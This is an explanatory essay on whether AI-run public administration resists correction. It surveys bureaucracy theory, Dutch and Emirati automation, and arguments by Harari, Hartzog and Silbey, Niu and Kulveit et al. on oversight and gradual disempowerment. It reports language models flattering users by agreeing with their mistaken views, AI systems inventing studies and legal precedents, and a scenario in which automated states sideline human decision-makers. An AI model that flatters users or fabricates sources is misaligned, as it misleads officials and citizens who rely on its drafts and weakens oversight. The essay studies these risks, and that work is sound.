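# Whether AI-run government administration entrenches itself and resists correction

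## How bureaucracies correct mistakes, and what AI now does in them

Automated administration is government in which software makes public decisions or does most of the work of preparing them, such as who gets a student grant, who owes a traffic fine, or whose tax return an inspector opens. For decades, most of this software only applied conditions that people had written down. Governments now also use models fitted to past data, and they have begun to use AI agents, which are language-model systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Some writers expect such an administration to entrench itself, meaning that its rules would persist even though the people entitled to change them would want them changed if they knew the facts. Others answer that AI makes little difference to entrenchment, or that it makes institutions easier to correct. Judging between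 these views requires knowing how public offices find their mistakes and why they so often fail to, which sociologists were studying well before those offices used AI.

### Rigid offices before AI

Most accounts of bureaucracy start from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), Weber described it as a set of offices, each with a fixed jurisdiction and supervised by a higher office. Trained officials work full time, keep written files, and apply general rules that they have had to learn. Anyone who dislikes a lower office's decision can appeal to the office above by a set procedure. Under the theory of administration that Weber reports, an agency with the power to regulate a matter by decree should set general rules for it rather than issue a new command for each case. Officials who apply a badly written rule will therefore repeat the same mistake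 many times.

Weber held that a bureaucracy, once fully established, is "among those social structures which are the hardest to destroy". Officials depend on the apparatus for their livelihood and outlook, and they share an interest in keeping it going. Only those at the very top can stop it. The public cannot replace it, because the work requires specialised training and practised habit, and chaos follows when the work stops. Weber thought followers of the anarchist Bakunin were naive to hope that destroying public documents would end domination, because people's habit of following the accustomed rules would outlast the documents.

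Weber thought the bureaucratic apparatus was nearly indestructible, but also that it works readily for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army need only replace the top officials. When Bismarck resigned, he was surprised to see his ministers go on running their offices unperturbed. So an apparatus can last for a century while its policies change with every government. Weber also denied that being indispensable is enough to give officials power, since slaves were just as indispensable to slave economies. But he thought a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing experts. This difference in expertise probably matters more than durability for correcting mistakes, because a minister cannot order a change to something he does not know is wrong.

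In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1957) tried to explain why officials cling to a rule that has stopped serving its purpose. He argued that an effective bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it demands strict devotion to the regulations, and officials come to value following a rule more than achieving its purpose. They then cannot adapt to cases that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee, and features that usually make the office efficient cause it to fail in those cases. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The American authorities refused him his citizenship papers because the expedition had broken his five years of continuous residence, although he had travelled on a ship under the American flag to a region that the United States had some claim to. Merton attributed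 such rigidity more to pride of craft, and to careers in which pensions and promotion by seniority reward caution, than to vested interests, which he thought were too easy an explanation.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the French sociologist Michel Crozier defined a bureaucratic organization as one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors". In most organizations, he argued, a steady flow of information about errors forces members to correct them, but in a bureaucratic one this feedback works badly. When a rule doesn't fit a case, there is pressure to make the rule more complete and more binding, but no pressure to drop it. Part of the reason is that, to prevent favouritism, the organization moves the power to interpret and change rules up to people whom those affected cannot reach, and who are therefore far from where the rules are applied. Crozier based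 the model on two French organizations and warned that it reflected its French data. He did not think the condition was universal, and he offered the analysis partly to counter Weber's picture of a relentless march towards large-scale organization.

Crozier's explanation applies to software better than Merton's does. A program has no career or pride in its work, so Merton's account applies at most to the people who commission and maintain it. Crozier's applies to any system, automated or not, in which news of errors doesn't reach anyone who can change the rule.

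### Correction channels

News of mistakes travels through correction channels: internal review, appeal, the courts, audit, the press, the legislature and, finally, elections. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how extensively the Netherlands had applied these to its officials by the end of the twentieth century. A superior had to sign many decisions. Municipal social services used to send welfare workers' decisions to a staff lawyer before issuing them. The General Administrative Law Act requires agencies to hear objections, and a citizen who is still dissatisfied can go to an administrative court without hiring a lawyer.

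Channels for correcting mistakes differ in who looks for them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared police patrols with fire alarms. On patrol, a legislature or an auditor examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With alarms, the legislature sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and acts when they do. They argued that if the United States Congress seldom patrols, it has not necessarily given up control, because alarms take less effort and direct its attention to places where somebody is already hurt. Ten years later Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, still found considerable disagreement about whether legislatures keep control when they delegate. Some scholars assumed that officials would use their expertise to mislead legislators and concluded that delegating power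 means giving it up, while others assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this.

Complaints reveal an error only if the person harmed notices the harm, recognises it as an error, and has the time and confidence to complain. People have little reason to report mistakes in their own favour. Routine inspections can find both kinds of error, but only if someone funds them and the inspectors know what to look for.

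A successful complaint may lead only to case correction, the reversal of one wrong decision. For example, a Dutch student objects to the size of her grant, and an official reviews her file and raises the amount. Rule correction changes or withdraws whatever produces the wrong decisions. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the administrative court rejected the student grant agency's interpretation of the law on travel expenses, which its designers had built into the software. If the agency then rewrites the program, every student benefits, including those who never complained. An agency can correct many cases without ever correcting the rule, since reversing a decision for each person who objects is often easier than admitting that the rule is wrong. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits case, it took years to move from case correction to rule correction.

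Self-reinforcement and resistance to correction are separate properties, though writers on entrenchment sometimes confuse them. An arrangement is self-reinforcing if its own operation makes it more likely to continue or harder to reverse. The Dutch student grants office is again an example. Once it had automated one step of an assessment, it had to standardise the earlier steps, which then became easy to automate. Each stage made it harder to return to individual judgement. A rule can also be hard to correct without reinforcing itself. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. The law that replaced this procedure did not allow such reductions, and only the legislature could restore them, but issuing more fines did not make the law harder to amend. Conversely, a process may reinforce itself and still stop as soon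 as a manager switches it off.

### From the counter to the system

Bovens and Zouridis based their account of how administration changed on two cases, the student grants office and traffic fines, and much of the present argument repeats that account.

At first the grants officials decided more or less as they saw fit. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis use the established term "street-level" for such a bureaucracy, in which the people who meet the public have wide discretion. The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s its officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed, conditions that encourage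 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 completed the change to what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer calculated and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. After a reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage the process, or answer questions and objections.

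Traffic fines moved most of the way from individual judgment to automation in one step. Until 1990, a speeding case could pass through a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, each free to take the circumstances into account. Afterwards, a camera photographed the number plate and a central collection agency sent the fine without anyone considering the case. At first, the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty. Drivers could appeal to the prosecutor, who would be the first person to consider the case, but few did.

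When software replaced the caseworkers, citizens could still file objections and go to court, but a superior no longer signed each decision and no colleague was there to notice something odd. For an ordinary decision, the citizen's complaint became the first check as well as the last resort. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the "fire alarms" remained, but much of the routine "police patrol" had gone. But automation also improved decisions. Software does not judge applicants by whether they came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Discretion moved to the system's designers, who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to link. A designer's mistake affects everyone, though there are fewer designers to monitor than there were caseworkers.

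The grants office did respond to failure. Management reorganised it in the 1990s because many students complained, employees disliked the conveyor-belt work, and the computers performed badly. The office then adopted a larger computer system, linked to those of other agencies. This resembles the pattern Crozier described, although the office also put people on a help desk. Bovens and Zouridis expected software to push agencies to centralise, formalise and standardise, which would make it easier to introduce more software. They limited the claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if-then structure, and left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returned to the thesis and named tax departments, social security agencies and the collectors of traffic fines as the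 core of the group it applies to, which also included inspectorates and regulators.

### What one has to inspect

All the software in the Dutch cases was rule-based, meaning it applied conditions written by people. When it comes to correcting mistakes, newer kinds of software differ mainly in what someone must examine to find an error. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a family housing benefit.

If a rule-based system produced the refusal, a lawyer and a programmer can read its conditions, compare each one with the statute, and run the family's figures through them by hand. The fault will be in a condition, in how the conditions combine, or in the data. Reading the rules may be slow when many schemes share one system, but they are written down, and a single well-chosen case can prove a rule wrong.

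A learned model has no such text, only numbers that a training procedure has fitted to past cases, such as old files that officials had marked as fraudulent or sound. One wrong refusal proves little, because such a model makes some mistakes even when it works as intended. The inspector has to find out what the old files contained, whether the model predicts fraud or only past suspicion of fraud, and how often it errs for each group across many cases whose right answer is known. An auditor with access to the data can check these things, but a family with one refusal letter can't.

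Inspecting an AI agent's work means examining the series of actions it took. The agent may have looked up the family's income in one database, misread a tenancy agreement, called a rule-based calculator that correctly processed the wrong figure, and drafted the letter. To find the mistake, inspectors need a record of these steps and of the instructions and permissions the agency gave the agent, not just the letter. The record of one case doesn't show how common the mistake is, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. Testers therefore have to put many trial applications through the system, and do so again when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

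### The Emirates' plan

The largest announced move to AI agents in government is in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, presented a framework to shift half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government's own account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, quotes him as saying that AI models can now run a series of actions without human intervention, and that AI will evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time. He did not specify what kind of improvements he meant. They could range from rewording a form to changing a rule, and if they include changing rules, AI would be correcting them without an official.

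Under the plan, ministries are to adopt the agents in phases, and wider use is to depend on continuous assessment of performance and impact. But the incentives for the people in charge favour speed. Over the two years, the government will assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in implementing it, and their grasp of the technology. None of the criteria that Sheikh Mohammed listed concerns wrong decisions or successful appeals. At the same meeting, the cabinet adopted policies that make digital records the official source of core data and let agencies collect data once and share it. This spares people from giving the same information repeatedly, but it also means that a wrong entry can spread to every agency that relies on it. A correction can spread the same way.

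Work since then has mostly been preparation. Sheikh Mohammed reviewed the project in May, according to the government's own account in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. The cabinet also approved a first package of AI-powered services for residents and businesses and began training 80,000 federal employees, as Middle East AI News reported in *UAE Cabinet approves first AI government service bundles*. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop that opened the project's strategic track, which covers policy and government performance, according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, that will give ministries models and tools, and two days later the government named 17 partners for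 it. The strategy aims to halve the time that government operations take, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent, and keep at least 90 per cent of the agents on secure government infrastructure, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*. Mira, an assistant for the public, is due in March 2027.

Nearly all of this has only been announced. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* gives the clearest report of agents in use. It describes early agents for public services that the government rolled out at a retreat of more than 400 ministers and senior officials. It also mentions Abu Dhabi's separate multibillion-dollar plan for a fully "AI-native" government by 2027, which is likewise a target. Only the older systems underneath, such as the UAE Pass identity system, are demonstrably running. In using such older software, the Emirates resemble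 the Netherlands, where software was deciding grants and fines before the end of the last century.

The significance of the UAE's one-half target depends on what the government counts. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, thought the target achievable if it includes AI-assisted services, particularly simple, high-volume ones. He told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that trust, governance and accountability problems still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC expected redesigning workflows and policies to be the hardest part and to take several years. If Roushdy is right, much of the Emirati government could meet the target with officials still pressing the button at a screen, as Dutch grants officers did around 1980.

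## The argument that AI weakens institutions' ability to correct themselves

An official who only presses a button to accept a computer's proposals still has the legal power to refuse them. Most writers who expect automated administration to entrench itself assume that officials will keep this power, but doubt that officials, or the ministers and voters above them, will still find out when it should be used.

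### Institutions that look for their own errors

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the argument its best-known form in *Nexus* (2024). He compares institutions by their self-correcting mechanisms, the routines they use to find and admit their own mistakes. Scientists can make a career out of showing that their colleagues were wrong. The United States Constitution tolerated slavery but included an amendment procedure, which Americans eventually used to abolish it. The Ten Commandments also accept slavery, listing slaves among the possessions one must not covet, but include no procedure for amendment. In a democracy, voters can dismiss a government that has failed, and courts and newspapers help them learn that it has. Harari grants that an institution that keeps announcing its errors weakens people's belief in its authority.

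Harari expects AI to gain power first as a bureaucrat, inside banks, courts and public offices. He worries that people can't correct a decision if they can't examine the grounds for it. One of his examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The maker kept the method secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could inspect how the program had arrived at the score. The state's supreme court still upheld the sentence in 2016.

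The case supports Harari only in part. The same court required written warnings about the limits of such scores in later cases. In the same year, journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests for thousands of defendants in one Florida county, which let them criticise the program's error rates without seeing its method. Loomis could not have done this from his own file. Secrecy was a greater obstacle to correcting his case than to criticising the program as a whole. Harari does not regard the outcome as settled, and he proposes public bodies whose staff would use their own AI tools to vet algorithms and explain the results to citizens.

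### How an institution might stop adapting

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026), law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They mean systems that work as designed, including language models, predictive models and automated decision systems. By an institution they mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, which organisations like courts and hospitals put into practice. They value institutions chiefly for their ability to adapt within a framework of fixed rules. Their argument concerns the "affordances" of AI, meaning the properties of a thing that encourage some uses and discourage others, as a mug's properties encourage people to lift it and drink.

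People are tempted to hand skilled work to AI because its output looks reliable and managers want to save money. Those who stop doing the work lose the ability to do it well. Hartzog and Silbey add that an employee who takes over a job learns it and adapts it to changed circumstances, but if software takes over, nobody learns the job. The software also depends on past data. Hartzog and Silbey cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that predictive AI can make good predictions only if nothing else changes.

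Suppose that landlords in a city start using a new kind of shared lease. The housing office's model was fitted to old files that contain no such leases, so it misreads them and rejects the applicants. A caseworker who read tenancy agreements all day would probably notice the problem by the third or fourth file. After ten years of automation, the office may no longer employ such a caseworker, and so would be unable to notice that its rule needed revising. Hartzog and Silbey have only early evidence that skills decline in this way. One study they rely on is a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI, which falls well short of showing that a public office can no longer recognise a bad rule.

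Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI also "short-circuits" decisions, meaning that it removes the points at which someone has to reflect or can object. If an insurer uses a filter to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient probably learns only that her costs have gone up. The insurer's staff don't see a rule either, so they can't question it or argue that it should apply only in some contexts. An official who has to apply a silly rule by hand can complain to her superior. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be an error in the warning system. Software has nothing at stake and no reason to disobey, so an institution that uses it to replace people like Petrov loses a source of dissent.

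In a footnote, Hartzog and Silbey credit the legal scholar Ari Waldman with an alternative description, that AI moves judgement upstream, for example from people who know healthcare to people who know coding. Bovens and Zouridis reported something similar from the Dutch grants office, and it weakens the claim that judgement disappears. If designers now exercise that judgement, they can still reflect on the rule, provided they learn of its failures.

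The remaining affordance is isolation. Changing a rule usually takes several people who trust one another enough to argue about it and then press for the change together. Hartzog and Silbey think that staff who deal with an agreeable chatbot instead of colleagues get less practice at this. They cite a study of "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the workers who had received some, 54 per cent came to see the sender as less creative, 49 per cent as less reliable and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. But a careless memo written without AI might well do the same damage, and the figures do not measure whether organisations revise their rules. This seems the weakest part of the argument for public administration.

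Hartzog and Silbey illustrate the effect on government with an imaginary taxpayer who contests a bill for $100,000 in back taxes. The tax authority tells her that it doesn't know exactly how its AI system produced the figure, but that it assumes the system is unbiased and free of calculation errors. An agency that answered this way would still have an appeal procedure, but the procedure could not correct anything. Hartzog and Silbey also cite the real case of Elsa, an AI system to which the US Food and Drug Administration has handed parts of its approval process, and which reportedly invents studies. Agency employees reported this, however, so in this case the people working with the system still caught its mistakes.

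Hartzog and Silbey argue that better safeguards would not solve these problems. They discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to allow AI into a bureaucracy only with clear human lines of accountability and only where staff can verify that it works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly weaken such rules, and that AI would harm institutions "even in its most optimal deployments". The first claim is a prediction about how organisations behave, and the Emirates' decision to assess ministers on speed gives it some support. The second is far stronger, and evidence that organisations weaken rules under pressure does not support it.

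### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that Hartzog and Silbey never state the baseline for their claim that AI destroys institutions. In his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he suggests that they compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to function, such as courts that always give reasons and newspapers that always hold power to account. Actual institutions fall well short of this. Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but Perlman thinks they should examine how bad the problems are and where AI might reduce them.

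The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, quotes an example from Perlman: for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all. Perlman therefore wants to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each application separately. Horwitz suggests reading Hartzog and Silbey as appealing to a precautionary principle, which holds that a sufficiently catastrophic and irreversible threat justifies acting before the evidence is complete.

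Perlman's objection is especially strong when applied to public offices. The organisations Crozier studied were failing to learn from their errors decades before any of them used machine learning. Hartzog and Silbey also praise hierarchy for making people accountable, whereas Crozier partly blamed distant superiors for the fact that bad rules survived. An office like that has little ability to adapt, so AI could not weaken that ability much.

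But an office that already corrects few of its mistakes can still get worse. Suppose caseworkers used to catch three of every ten wrongful refusals, and after automation they catch one. The office has become harder to correct, and if the people who could do the work by hand have left, going back will be slow. Perlman's reply does not refute this part of Hartzog and Silbey's argument, and his question makes it easier to test, because a researcher can count the errors an agency catches before and after it adopts a system. Their broader claim that AI's design dooms institutions in general does not hold up against his reply. To establish it, they would have to show that even the best uses of AI leave actual institutions worse off, including courts where many people now appear without a lawyer.

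Horwitz does not think the question of the baseline matters much. He admires the paper for treating institutions as social processes with roles and norms, when most writing about AI looks only at outputs. But he thinks commitment to those roles was fading well before AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. If he is right, studies of individual agencies will be hard to interpret, because an agency that adopts AI and then stops learning from its mistakes may have done both because its staff and leaders had already stopped caring about its purpose.

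### Signing what someone else has prepared

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, makes a narrower argument about who holds control when an official keeps the final say. Niu separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information a decision needs. An official who can approve a prepared decision in seconds, but would need hours to check it, comes to depend on whoever prepared it. Niu calls this the verification gap. Weber's minister had a similar difficulty with trained officials, though he could at least question them. Niu takes three mechanisms from the history of imperial China, where emperors held final authority but could not read everything sent from the provinces.

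In the first episode, dissent becomes dangerous. Zhao Gao, chancellor under the second Qin emperor, was planning a revolt and wanted to know who would obey him. He presented a deer at court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked whether the chancellor was mistaken. Some officials kept silent, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer secretly prosecuted. Everyone at court now knew they could be punished for contradicting the chancellor, and officials stopped giving the emperor accurate reports.

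Niu sees a modern counterpart in the way developers train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers prefer agreement and confidence, the language model learns to supply both. Niu cites research in which models agreed with users' mistaken opinions. A policymaker who asks about a plan she already favours may therefore get a confirmation that looks objective.

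The parallel with the Qin court is loose. The emperor correctly said the animal was a deer, and officials called it a horse to please the chancellor. A sycophantic language model would have agreed with the emperor. Niu's paper also describes a closer match, an official who thinks the software is wrong. If she overrides it and makes a mistake, she bears full responsibility for ignoring an advanced tool. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can often blame the system. Like the Qin officials, she has a reason to endorse something she believes is false, even though nobody has threatened her.

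At the Tang court, intermediaries influenced the emperor's decisions by controlling which reports reached him and when. After the An Lushan rebellion, the emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they turned to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs who became Commissioners for Privy Affairs began as messengers and gradually gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others. They could sometimes influence a decision without falsifying anything, since a famine report that arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign played no part in his decision.

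Niu compares these commissioners to retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the closest matches to a language model. The software converts the question and each document into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and measures how closely each document's vector points in the same direction as the question's. This measure, called cosine similarity, is the dot product *q · d* of the question and document vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The language model receives only the *k* documents with the highest scores.

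Suppose *k* is ten and an official asks for material on a family's undeclared income. A tribunal ruling that would forbid the refusal she is about to sign ranks eleventh, because it discusses "household composition" and hardly uses the word "income". She sees ten relevant documents and no sign of the eleventh. Nobody intended to hide the ruling, so its omission is harder to suspect than a eunuch's deliberate one.

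In Niu's Ming example, the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself, but then could not handle the volume of documents. Secretaries in a new Grand Secretariat read each document and attached a slip with a draft reply. The emperor could approve the slip with his vermilion brush or write a different answer. According to the dynastic history that Niu quotes, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed and dismissed whatever they rejected.

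An official with an AI draft is in much the same position. For her, checking is worthwhile only if the expected harm to her from a mistake outweighs the effort. As the system improves, mistakes become rarer and she checks less, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes gets through. Experiments on automation bias can test how far officials behave this way. Niu thinks language models make the problem worse because a false draft reads as smoothly as a true one.

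Niu's main illustration is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He had the authority to reject the draft but did not check it. But the other side's lawyers and the judge could not find the cases, and the judge sanctioned him. Unlike a court, a benefits office usually has no opposing party with a strong reason to check, only the applicant.

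At times Niu comes close to calling the trap inevitable, but the paper's remedies assume that institutions can resist it. For decisions with serious consequences, the system would produce an "evidence bundle" that lists what it used, what it found but excluded, and what it cut for length, with a standard code for each exclusion. Officials would face a compulsory delay and have to record their reasons before approving. A separate unit would have the power to block the release of a system, and every draft would come with a counter-argument. Unlike a Tang court eunuch, who left no record when he held back a report, retrieval software can record every document it passed over, though this helps only if the agency asks for the record and somebody reads it.

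### Fewer failures or fewer reports?

Niu also ran a small statistical test. If digitised administration absorbs its own failures, the public should hear of AI failures less often as a government puts more of its services online. The data cover ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a catalogue compiled from press reports and other public sources, contains at least one incident for a given country and year. The measure of digitisation is the Online Service Index, with which the United Nations rates the scope and sophistication of governments' online services. In outline, the model is:

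*recorded(i, t) = β × services(i, t−1) + country(i) + trend(t) + error(i, t)*

Here *i* is the country and *t* is the year. The country term removes all differences between countries that stay constant over the period, so the model compares each country with itself. The model uses the previous year's services, which leaves eight usable years per country and 80 observations in total.

Niu estimates β at −1.004 (standard error 0.498). The index runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database contains any incident for that country in the following year. The result is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the conventional 5 per cent. With only ten countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.1 to +0.1, which is consistent with either a very large effect or none.

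As a check, Niu fitted a conditional logit, a model that uses only the countries where the outcome changed during the period. Four countries had an incident either in every year or in none, so this estimate rests on six countries and 48 observations. The coefficient of −6.337 (standard error 3.190) is narrowly significant at the 5 per cent level. Taken at face value, a rise of 0.1 in the index roughly halves the odds of a recorded incident. But six countries are very few for this kind of significance test, and all six come from the original sample of ten.

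More online services were not clearly associated with fewer incidents per million inhabitants (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu infers that digitisation affects whether failures become public and has no clear effect on their scale once they do. Niu describes this measure as conditional on an incident having been recorded, but the regression uses all 80 observations, including years without an incident, so it doesn't isolate the scale of the failures that became public.

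The data have other weaknesses. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 annual observations contain less independent information than 80 separate measurements would. The database also covers failures by companies as well as governments, and it isn't obvious why better online government services should reduce news coverage of, for example, a crash caused by a car maker's software.

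More and better data of the same kind would not resolve the main difficulty. The number of recorded failures is the number of failures multiplied by the share that become public. A government with 20 failures, one in ten of which becomes public, has two on record, and so does a government with four failures, half of which become public. An observer with only the public record cannot tell the two apart. Niu calls this observational equivalence and concedes that the study cannot rule out that highly digitised governments are simply safer.

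Niu cites Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits case to show that the less comforting reading is plausible. In both, a highly digitised government did serious harm for years with little public attention. The cases don't show how often this happens, since inquiries rarely examine agencies that work well. Finding out would require measuring failures directly, for example by having experienced officials redo a random sample of decisions without seeing the software's answer. Comparing the errors they found with those citizens had reported would show what share normally comes to light. McCubbins and Schwartz call this kind of active checking "police patrol" oversight, and here it would test "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on citizens to report problems.

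### The argument as four premises

Harari, Hartzog and Silbey, and Niu describe different failures, but their arguments draw on a common set of claims:

1. Once an agency has put a rule into software, changing the rule becomes more expensive as the system grows and other systems come to depend on it.
2. Officials who review the software's output catch fewer wrong decisions than officials did when they handled the cases themselves.
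3. Fewer of the remaining errors reach anyone who has the power to change the rule.
4. The system's outputs enter the records by which the agency later judges or retrains it, so its errors come to look like evidence that it was right.

If all four are true, a harmful rule can become entrenched. Rising costs and evidence supplied by the system itself would also make the arrangement self-reinforcing. Weak review and unheard complaints only make it hard to correct, though weak review would also make it self-reinforcing if reviewers lost their skill through lack of practice.

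None of these arguments depends on all four premises. Harari relies mainly on the premise that errors stay hidden, because he thinks people can't challenge decisions whose grounds they can't see. Hartzog and Silbey rely above all on weaker review, since they argue that institutions stop adapting when staff lose the skill to notice a problem or the opportunity to object. They expect institutions to become "ossified" because of lost expertise and unthinking enforcement rather than the price of rewriting software. Niu needs both weak review and hidden errors, but not rising costs, because an agency could replace its drafting software overnight and its officials would be just as dependent on the replacement. The premise about self-supplied evidence appears only in Niu's argument that a system which defines the measure of its own success will drift away from its purpose.

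The premises about review and surfacing also depend on each other. Suppose that reviewers catch half of all wrong decisions and that complaints expose half of the rest. A quarter then go uncorrected. If reviewers become careless and catch only a fifth, the uncorrected share rises to 40 per cent. But if the agency also makes complaining so easy that complaints expose 70 per cent of what reviewers miss, the share falls to 24 per cent, slightly below the original quarter. Evidence that officials have become worse at checking is therefore not enough to show that the agency as a whole corrects itself less.

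None of the four premises requires AI to have aims of its own. Harari calls AI an agent, but a simple secret formula would have left Loomis in the same position. Hartzog and Silbey's argument partly depends on AI having no aims, since they fear software that will never refuse an order. They told an interviewer that AI does most of this damage while working exactly as intended, according to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. Niu thinks it is enough for a machine to produce agreeable answers that users cannot realistically check. Even if a supplier proved that its model had no hidden goals, the housing office would still need someone who could recognise a wrongful refusal.

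## The argument that an automated state stops needing its citizens

An office can learn that it wrongly refused a family housing benefit and still do nothing. Harari, Niu, and Hartzog and Silbey mostly ask whether news of a mistake will reach someone who can act on it. A separate argument concerns why that person would act. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states look after people largely because they need them, and that AI could end that need. People would then slowly lose influence over the state, the economy and culture, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

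### What states need from people

On this account, citizens influence a state by voting, protesting and answering consultations, but also by supplying the taxes, labour, soldiers and everyday compliance with the law that it can't do without. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that supplying these necessities gives citizens more influence. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their subjects did much to make states more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its police. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education because they needed to, and Kulveit and colleagues count this among the causes of the democracies that emerged two generations later.

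AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens for tax revenue. If AI systems come to do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the profits they generate. A government would then gain little by educating its citizens or keeping them productive, and it would risk little revenue by taking away their rights.

Nobody has seen a state that doesn't need its people, so it is hard to check how much a government's good behaviour depends on needing them. Pensioners are an awkward case for the argument, because many democracies spend heavily on them without needing them as workers or soldiers. An obvious explanation is that pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them one day, so the state is still serving people it needs. Both explanations fit the facts, but if voting is the main reason for this spending, losing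 economic importance would be less dangerous for citizens than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The tax argument also concerns a much later stage than the automation of public offices. A government that replaces its benefits caseworkers with software loses the caseworkers immediately, but it still depends on taxes from other people's wages.

### Orders that need many hands

Soldiers and police tie a government to the population in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If a government badly mistreats the groups its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Civil servants have a milder version of the same power, because they interpret the law as they apply it. This is partly why rulers find it attractive to replace these people with AI. AI systems that remain under control don't take bribes,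 build a following of their own or object on grounds of conscience. An honest reformer may want an administration that doesn't take bribes as much as a tyrant wants one that doesn't object.

Suppose a minister wants to cut off housing benefit in districts that voted against him. If 400 caseworkers handle the claims, he needs most of them to go along with it, and any one of them can stall, refuse or call a journalist. If software handles the claims, he may need only one engineer to add a condition about postcodes, so far fewer people can stop the order.

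Human refusal has been an unreliable check, though. The officials Weber described went on working for whoever took control. A program that treats certain postcodes differently also leaves a trace that an auditor could find, whereas a spoken instruction to 400 caseworkers might leave none. Designers could build software to reject instructions that lack legal authority, although this protects nobody if the minister can have the safeguard removed. How much protection is lost when software replaces officials therefore depends on how often the officials would have refused. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how often, and it presumably varies a great deal between an independent civil service and one that a ruling party appoints.

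### Elections that change less

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live well, but their share of influence shrinks. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. Oversight boards would also continue, but they might need other AI systems to understand the ones they oversee. Under absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or the means to live. The state would pursue its own survival, the law would become too complicated to follow without a machine, and human decisions would come to look like a security risk to be removed.

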